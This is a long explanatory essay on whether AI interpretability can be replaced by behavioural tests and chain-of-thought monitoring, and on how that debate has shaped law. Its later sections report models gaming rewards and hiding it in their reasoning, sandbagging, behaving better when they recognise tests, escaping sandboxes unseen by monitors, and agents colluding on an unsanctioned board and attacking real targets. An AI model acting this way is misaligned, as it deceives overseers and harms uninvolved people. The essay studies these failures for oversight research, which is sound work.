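
About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million words and word fragments. That leaves around 12 million in use, or about 1% of the billion features Amodei later guessed at. Some of the dead features may stand for things too rare to appear in the sample.

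Altman spoke in Geneva nine days after the study came out. He admitted that interpretability was still unsolved and said that some of the research was exciting, and both remarks summarized the study accurately.

OpenAI's own results were similar. On 6 June, a week after the interview, the company published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When the researchers passed GPT-4's activity through it, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sutskever, who had just left OpenAI, was a co-author. OpenAI must have had most of these results when Altman spoke, so he had good evidence from his own company that the features missed a lot of what made GPT-4 work.

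### Tracing a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. Among other things, it found that the model adds numbers using two parallel calculations.

The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces a layer's activity, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's calculation. Anthropic's version had 30 million features across all the layers. For each prompt, the researchers built a stand-in for the model from these features and added corrections wherever it differed from the real one. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, discarded the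 weak links, and grouped and named the remaining features by hand to produce a diagram. They then changed some of the features in the real model to test whether its answer changed as the diagram predicted.

When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found that features for Texas became active before it answered Austin, suggesting that it had not just memorised a link between the two cities. When they replaced these with features for California, Claude answered Sacramento. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before it began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until it reached the rhyme.

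"On the Biology of a Large Language Model," a 2025 Anthropic paper, reported that its attribution graphs gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts tried. This is the closest the field has to an overall success rate, but it probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, mostly short ones on subjects they hoped to explain, and judged which accounts were satisfying. The paper adds that even the successful accounts covered only a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model's attention heads attended to, so they may explain very little when the interesting question is why the model attended to one word instead of another.

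Amodei published his essay on interpretability the following month. His excitement about the research and his alarm at how little anyone understood are both consistent with a success rate of a quarter on handpicked prompts.

### Google DeepMind's disappointing test

While Anthropic was building on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was losing confidence in them. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so nobody can directly check whether an autoencoder has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that if autoencoders really found the concepts a model uses, they should be useful in practice. They tested autoencoders on a task people care about, against a method that needs less compute.

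The researchers compared two methods of detecting users with harmful intentions from activity inside Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The method that needed less computation was a linear probe. It uses examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless to learn a weight for each number in the model's activity. It then adds up the weighted numbers and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. They trained both methods on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, and others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers then tested both methods on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

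The researchers expected the autoencoder to do well on the new prompts, because a detector that relies on a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn an accident of the training data than a linear probe, which can use every number. But the linear probe was almost perfect, while the best single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features handled the training data but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

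A further test helps explain why. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activity also did worse than one trained on the original, so the copy had lost some information about harmful intent. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the autoencoder missed. Smith and colleagues couldn't say which, but either would be a problem for anyone hoping to use features to detect harmful intent.

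Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods matched or beat autoencoders at detecting known concepts, which makes it less likely that the earlier bad result came from an unlucky choice of task. Smith and colleagues made autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

Autoencoders did help the team notice an unexpected problem. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways, such as ending in a bracket, which a detector could have learned instead of harm. To build a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for and collect examples, whereas an autoencoder can help them find problems nobody had thought of. *Position* gives this as the main reason to keep using autoencoders. Amodei's imagined scan would need to detect both known dangers and unforeseen ones,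 and DeepMind's results count against autoencoders mainly for the known ones.

When the team turned to more practical work that December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described even near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach" for several reasons. The error in autoencoders' copies shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which hides what the first part did. Models now also work through long chains of thought and use other software, so one answer can depend on thousands of steps.

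The team preferred work like Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests. The model misbehaved in 0% of one set of tests before the researchers adjusted its activity, using the difference between a single pair of contrasting prompts, and in about 8% afterwards. The researchers could do this despite having a very incomplete picture of how Claude worked.

One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries this way, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be good for. Another, a sceptic for years, thought the outcome had been foreseeable. The team didn't say that ambitious work should stop. Later that month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free set of autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Most university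 groups couldn't afford to train such a set, so the release made the tools cheaper for others to use while the team that built them was moving on.

### Whether the neurons were readable all along

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check whether autoencoders recovered them. The autoencoders reproduced most of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. Researchers had often measured progress by how well an autoencoder reproduced its data, but this result shows that it can do so with mostly wrong features. Artificial data may be harder or easier to untangle than a real model's activity, so the 9% figure doesn't directly apply to real models.

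Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. This suggested that neurons were more useful for explaining models than their reputation implied. Researchers could then trace computations through the model itself and avoid the errors introduced by an approximate copy.

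Cammarata went further in October. He and Olah had worked on the InceptionV1 circuit that became the standard example of superposition, in which the network spread its car feature over neurons for dogs. He now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network recombines those neurons into a car feature. He also retrained the network with design improvements that have become routine since 2014. He judges that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer are now easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none that were readable.

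He then looked at language models, mainly Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts the two directions, or "poles", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings acquired them by a series of sensible steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

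Cammarata's results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 study, in which the median neuron scored 0. The models and tools differ enormously, but part of the gap comes from the standard each study used. Bricken and colleagues counted weak activity, while Cammarata says his percentages depend on how much weak activity he includes and what he counts as a single job. He calls the audits preliminary.

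In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each stretch of text they gave to a newer Qwen model. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so on average its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations that people can interpret. This average is less reassuring for safety, because a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on the weak activations and barely affect the average loss.

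Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them much as OpenAI had in 2023. Using only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. That figure overstates how good the descriptions are, because the alternative was random text, which seldom resembles what a neuron detects. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage they thought could be undone. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. They and Cammarata work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, so they have a commercial reason to be hopeful.

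Two researchers at Anthropic, which had done more than any other lab to turn the field away from studying neurons, reached similar conclusions that November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, think earlier researchers paid too much attention to what makes a neuron active and too little to what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1-8B responds to both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, as researchers had long believed, but most of those neurons were related to the fact.

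In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap used readable neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found much the same about autoencoder features. A simple trained detector remains hard to beat when people can name a danger and give examples of it.

### From readable parts to the whole

The case for neurons leaves out a language model's attention heads and the running total that passes from layer to layer, to which heads and neurons both add their results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical model packs many features into this total but not into its neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which looked at the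 running total, was still dealing with real superposition.

A result from the same month suggests that features may not be the right way to describe that total either. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that a feature keeps its meaning as it gets stronger, so a stronger Golden Gate Bridge pattern still represents the bridge. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single pattern that pushed a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found two patterns that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated third. These cases show that a label that is right at one strength can be wrong at another, but because he set out to find them, they don't show how often models work this way in normal use.

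Some researchers now try to read a model's state without splitting it into parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Both were rewarded for how closely the rebuilt activity matched the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped its auditors find cases where the model represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Even a true description covers only what the model is representing at that moment and doesn't explain how the model arrived at it.

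Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. Even on the most hopeful figures, between 65,000 and 130,000 of those poles remain unexplained, if Cammarata's estimate holds for the whole model. Someone who could read all the other poles would have something like a dictionary of the model's parts, but to explain one answer, they would still have to work out which parts mattered and how they combined. Anthropic's team did this to its own satisfaction for about a quarter of the prompts it tried in 2025.

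## Whether tests and a model's own account can replace looking inside

Nobody can yet trace most of what a large model computes, so labs judge their models mainly by reading their written reasoning and testing their behavior. Altman thinks that can be enough, since people trust each other without examining each other's neurons. Amodei thinks a deceptive model could pass both checks. Experiments since 2023 have given some idea of how often each check goes wrong.

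### Asking the model for its reasons

At Davos, Altman suggested asking an AI system why it reached an answer and deciding whether its reasons sound reasonable. Researchers test how far such reasons can be trusted by adding a hint to a question to push the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether the model mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions from 13 sets of reasoning problems. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was (A). In others, the user said they thought a particular answer was right. When these nudges pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that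 went along with a nudge, and only one mentioned the nudge.

One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. Without a nudge, the model wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of the game. When nudged towards "implausible", it instead wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. A football fan would have caught the mistake, but other people might have found the explanation reasonable.

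Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which might make their explanations more faithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by asking models each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer (A), and examining the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the prompt presented the hint as information obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the models weren't simply being brief.

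The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a planted shortcut to a high score. In most of these tasks, it learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time and mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

No single percentage describes how faithful a model is. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than older models, but notes that this doesn't make them highly faithful in absolute terms. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using one.

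A lab can't use good test scores as evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful either. *RFEval* (2026) gave models a piece of reasoning that argued for a wrong answer and checked whether their final answers followed from it, so a model that followed it to the wrong answer counted as faithful. Across models and tasks, the relationship between accuracy and faithfulness was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

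*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against this measure because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation leaves things out. A doctor who correctly describes how the symptoms led to a diagnosis hasn't misled anyone by not mentioning that a nurse suggested it first. This is a good reason not to conclude from Anthropic's 25% figure that the other 75% of explanations were false. The argument is less reassuring for someone trying to catch a dangerous model, because the explanation may leave out the influence they need to know about.

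### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The hint experiments use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can show that an explanation is incomplete but not how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's March 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku could sometimes show both, most clearly for addition.

Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One made a rough estimate, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Claude answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Its own explanation, that it had carried the 1, described neither calculation.

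This mismatch needn't be deception, because nothing in Claude's training forces its explanation of arithmetic to match its calculation. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, who mostly use the schoolbook method, but learned to do it by having its weights adjusted until its answers were right. The same mismatch is presumably possible in much else that models can do.

In a harder example, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate, and multiply it by 5. In one attempt it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of calculation. When the prompt added that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning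 changed to fit. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, a wrong suggestion made no difference because Claude actually calculated the root.

Someone reading only the text would see orderly steps leading to an answer in both problems. Looking inside the model showed which steps had produced the answer and which Claude had chosen to fit it. But the researchers already suspected what they would find, and they had picked short problems. Finding an unfaithful step in thousands of words of reasoning about an unfamiliar subject would be much harder.

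### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Claude did its addition without writing anything down and explained it afterwards. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is different, because the model can use it like scratch paper. If a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing anything down, some intermediate results have to appear in the text, where a person or another AI can read them.

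OpenAI has tried to protect this. When it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it would not train the chain of thought to comply with company policy or to please users. A model that has learned to write acceptable reasoning may keep writing it regardless of what it is doing. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for reasoning that mentioned cheating on programming tasks, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

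Untrained reasoning may contain things a company doesn't want its product to tell people. Partly for this reason, OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, though it also cited competition. At Davos, Altman had imagined people reading a model's steps and judging them for themselves, but users can't see the reasoning that OpenAI considers most informative.

In July 2025, 40 researchers from several companies published a paper defending the practice of reading models' chains of thought. DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg was among them, and Sutskever and Hinton endorsed the paper, according to Al-Sibai in *Top AI Researchers Concerned They’re Losing the Ability to Understand*. The paper argued that written reasoning lets people see an "intent to misbehave", but that there was "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist". Advanced models might stop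 needing to write their reasoning down, or might disguise it if they detected that someone was reading it. The researchers asked developers to find out what makes reasoning readable so that they could preserve it. Bowen Baker of OpenAI, a coauthor, warned that readable reasoning might disappear within a few years unless researchers gave it serious attention.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has tracked how easily a monitor can catch a model doing something wrong. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

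The scratch-paper argument in particular is getting weaker. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

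OpenAI's chief executive had expected models to explain themselves, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September 2026 that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, Axios reported. OpenAI also said it hadn't intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning. If so, the company's policy of leaving the chain of thought alone may have worked as designed and still not been enough. The policy avoids teaching a model to disguise its reasoning, but it can't stop a more capable model from needing to write less of it.

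AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide. For now, a suspicious chain of thought is a very good reason to investigate, but finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### When a model suspects a test

A lab can use test results to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use only if the model behaves much the same in both. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those nine. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of the tests, and the lab will think it ten times safer than it is. Running more tests will make the 0.5% estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to 5%.

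凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded it was in a test or behaved differently.

Anthropic has a narrower measure, in which its researchers use interpretability tools to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated safety audit, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the model's system card, the report Anthropic published with it. The company acknowledges that test awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also names as a limitation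 the possibility that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how far to discount the audit. If a model became slightly more polite in tests, for example, that would be no cause for alarm.

A small experiment on Mythos's sister model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving the model a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple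 of days, on one task, and calls it very tentative.

Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest across all the author's temptations, cheating about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The author came to think Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have thought Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

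Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers had earlier decided this sort of behaviour by Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't malicious, since people also behave better when someone is watching. They may be right about the motive, but a company still can't rely on the test to learn what the model will do unobserved.

It is also dangerous for a model to mistake real targets for simulated ones. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would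 harm real people. Asking the model would therefore have produced a correct answer but false reassurance about how it would act.

Labs can make tests more realistic, but models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. AISI reports that every model in one of its studies could do this reliably when prompted, by comparing test scenarios with records of real use. Neither of the Claude models in that study tried to sabotage safety research of its own accord. AISI calls this encouraging but couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. A lab can also suppress that recognition inside the model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. This makes the test more trustworthy, but it requires interpretability, so the test can't replace looking inside the model.

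### What the July 2026 attack says about control

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the problem can't only have been that models behave better when observed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

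OpenAI lost control of agents while it was measuring their behaviour. Supporters of testing can fairly reply that stronger isolation and closer monitoring, neither of which requires understanding a neural network, might have stopped the attack. The investigation also provides some of the best evidence that reading chains of thought is useful. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, which showed why agents joined an attack they recognised was outside their assigned task. But the investigators read the transcripts only after the attack, and there was so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI let them publish only thirty raw extracts.

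Monitors that watch only an agent's actions have a harder job. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while such a monitor watched. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the most weakly protected sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested the model without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Even so, the trend is bad for a company that hopes to rely on watching what its models do.

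### The search for a hidden objective

If both substitutes are getting weaker, it matters whether looking inside works any better. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude a secret objective and had other researchers try to find it.

The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Claude on invented documents about a study of these flaws. The documents said that reward models overrated, for example, recipes containing chocolate and poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded Claude for exploiting some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. Claude then began to exploit flaws it had only read about, including the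 one about poems, which suggested that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. Claude was reluctant to reveal the objective when people asked about it directly.

Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning.

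Supporters of interpretability often cite this result, and it shows that outsiders who can only talk to a model are at a serious disadvantage. The result is weaker evidence for looking inside the model, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A team could have found those documents by searching for the right words. Four teams is also a very small sample.

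Anthropic's researchers later traced the same model's computation. One feature that represented the reward models' flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when they removed the conversation format from the same text. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability that Claude would begin an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. They had found part of the objective inside the model, though this time they knew what to look for. When Claude recommended chocolate in response to a question about soup, the recommendation came mostly from a separate habit that had little to do with these features.

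A later experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was less encouraging. One group of researchers trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. A second group tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably, whether it studied their behaviour or their internals. Training the underperforming models a little further on a correct example brought out their full ability, but the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

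The first group was trying to beat the second, so this was probably a harder test than the search for Claude's objective. A model that tries to avoid detection would presumably be hard to catch too. Looking inside a model can reveal things that talking to it doesn't, but there isn't yet good evidence that it works reliably against a model that is hiding something.

### What would settle the dispute

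A larger and fairer version of the search for a hidden objective would help most. The organisers would take 100 copies of a current frontier model, plant a dangerous tendency in 50 of them, and train some of those 50 to behave well whenever they recognised a test. They would randomly assign auditors to two groups with the same training data, time and computing power. Both groups could run tests and read the models' reasoning, but only one could look inside the models. The organisers would then count the dangerous models each group missed and the harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

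If the auditors without internal access found 48 of the 50 faults and those with access found 49, Altman would be right that companies can manage without interpretability, at least for faults of this kind. If those without access found 20 and those with access found 45 without raising more false alarms, it would be very hard to defend releasing a powerful model based only on its tests and its own explanations.

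Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the auditors would also have to predict how real models would behave. Before a release, each group could write down how it expected the model to misbehave and how often, and seal the forecast for six months. Comparing the forecasts with what happened would show which kind of evidence had led to better predictions. This test would work only if companies published every serious incident, including embarrassing ones.

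Both groups might do badly. Altman would then be wrong about substitutes for looking inside a model, but Amodei would still have no method that worked. The labs would have to decide whether to release models that nobody knew how to check.

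## Effects on lawmakers and regulators

Governments could make that decision for the labs, or at least set conditions for it, and lab leaders have been advising them since 2016. Academics, campaigners and civil servants were saying much the same thing about black boxes as Altman and Amodei, so when the idea appears in an official document, it may not have come from either man. One of the most important laws on the subject is older than any of the leaders' statements about it.

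Four tests help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. The official text quotes or cites the leader.
2. The leader spoke early enough to affect the text.
3. The text contains something specific to the leader's version of the claim, such as Amodei's idea of scanning models for faults.
4. No other source explains the text as well.

A leader can't have influenced a text that fails the second test. Failing the first test is less conclusive, because officials often adopt an idea without crediting anyone. A company can also change a law by persuading lawmakers to delete a clause, without necessarily changing anyone's mind about whether people understand neural networks.

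### Rights to an explanation

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, seven months before Brockman first testified to the Senate. Under the regulation, a company that makes certain important decisions about people entirely by computer must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble, which guides courts but creates no duties of its own, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

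The regulation fails the second test. Its wording also clearly comes from a 1995 EU directive, which already gave people a right to know "the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee went further in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, saying it was "not acceptable to deploy" a system that could substantially affect someone's life "unless it can generate a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. Clark testified to Congress the same month, so the committee could have encountered the labs' ideas, but no lab leader had asked for anything so strict. Scientists and lawyers had been discussing unexplained decisions for years, and that discussion is a much more likely source of the recommendation.

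Parliament never made the proposal law. If it had, a British bank could not have used a large chatbot to judge loan applications at the time, and still could not today.

### The Bletchley summit and the international reports

Lab leaders had much better access to ministers by November 2023, when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis together that May. In a speech a week before the summit, he said that AI companies "don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of". He used this lack of understanding as a reason both for the government to test models itself and to delay legislating for "something we don't yet fully understand".

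The declaration that governments signed at the summit attributes problems of control partly to AI's capabilities, which "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The timing is consistent with the lab leaders having influenced this wording, and Sunak had heard from them in person. But the sentence is about what models can do, not how they compute their answers, and it doesn't mention anyone by name. Warnings from other people could explain the wording just as well. Hinton had resigned from Google that spring to warn about AI, and Ian Hogarth, who ran the British government's AI taskforce, had published a warning about the race to build it before he took the job.

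Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its interim edition of May 2024 said that developers "still understand little" about how their models operate. Later editions, including the 2026 edition, kept this general view. The reports cite research papers, some by the labs' own staff, so the labs influenced them through their research. But the reports would probably have reached the same conclusion even if no chief executive had mentioned the subject.

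### What officials made of the 2023 claim

Andreessen Horowitz told both governments in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The House of Lords committee that received the firm's evidence published its report in February 2024. The committee cited the firm on other points, including the case for policies that support innovation. But in explaining how language models work, it cited evidence from the charity Sense about Science and wrote that people typically call the process a black box because it is "not always possible to trace exactly how a model uses a particular input".

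The committee later listed "interpreting black-box processes" among the problems that made it unclear how soon anyone should use these models in critical work. The footnote cites six organisations, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one because they wrote jointly. This is unusually direct evidence of a lab informing an official text about opacity, but it doesn't show that Hassabis or Pichai persuaded anyone. The citation is to company evidence, covers several problems, and appears alongside similar evidence from Microsoft, the Royal Statistical Society and others.

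The White House doesn't seem to have believed the claim either. President Biden had issued his executive order before the firm's letter arrived, and his officials continued to carry it out. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended against restricting open models for the time being, as the firm wanted. But it did so because it lacked enough evidence to justify restrictions, not because anyone could now see how the models worked.

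Some politicians resented the emphasis on opacity. At the Senate hearing of May 2025, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, complained that Biden's order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and so prepared the way for audits and certifications. The firm's complaint in 2023 was similar. Cruz objected to how regulators used the claim, but he didn't say in his opening statement that it was false.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

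The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a month after Sutskever told Kahn that nobody understood neural networks, though officials had started work on it well before his remark. The proposal included an early version of the law's main rule on opacity, which requires AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system. The final law of 2024 also gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in them.

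Neither rule requires anyone to work out how an AI system produces its output. A company might satisfy the first by giving good instructions on what a score means and when it is unreliable. The second requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision. An employer can say that a program ranked an applicant low and that the ranking counted heavily, without knowing how the program produced it.

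Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of the most powerful of these models must "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools", including adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

Time magazine reported that OpenAI influenced the EU's AI Act, after obtaining a paper the company had sent to EU officials in 2022. OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3 was not "a high-risk system" in itself, and the final text does not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. The timing and the specific match support Time's account, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, which makes OpenAI's own influence harder to isolate. OpenAI's argument was also about who should bear the law's duties, and it didn't depend on how well the company understood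 GPT-3.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise "state-of-the-art model evaluations" and, in many cases, outside evaluators. The code mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought as an example of an emerging safeguard but does not require it. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting and borrowed heavily from safety policies the labs had already published. The labs' practices therefore shaped the code more visibly than their leaders' remarks about understanding did.

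### The White House plan of July 2025

The same month, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes models hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a government research programme on interpretability, control and robustness.

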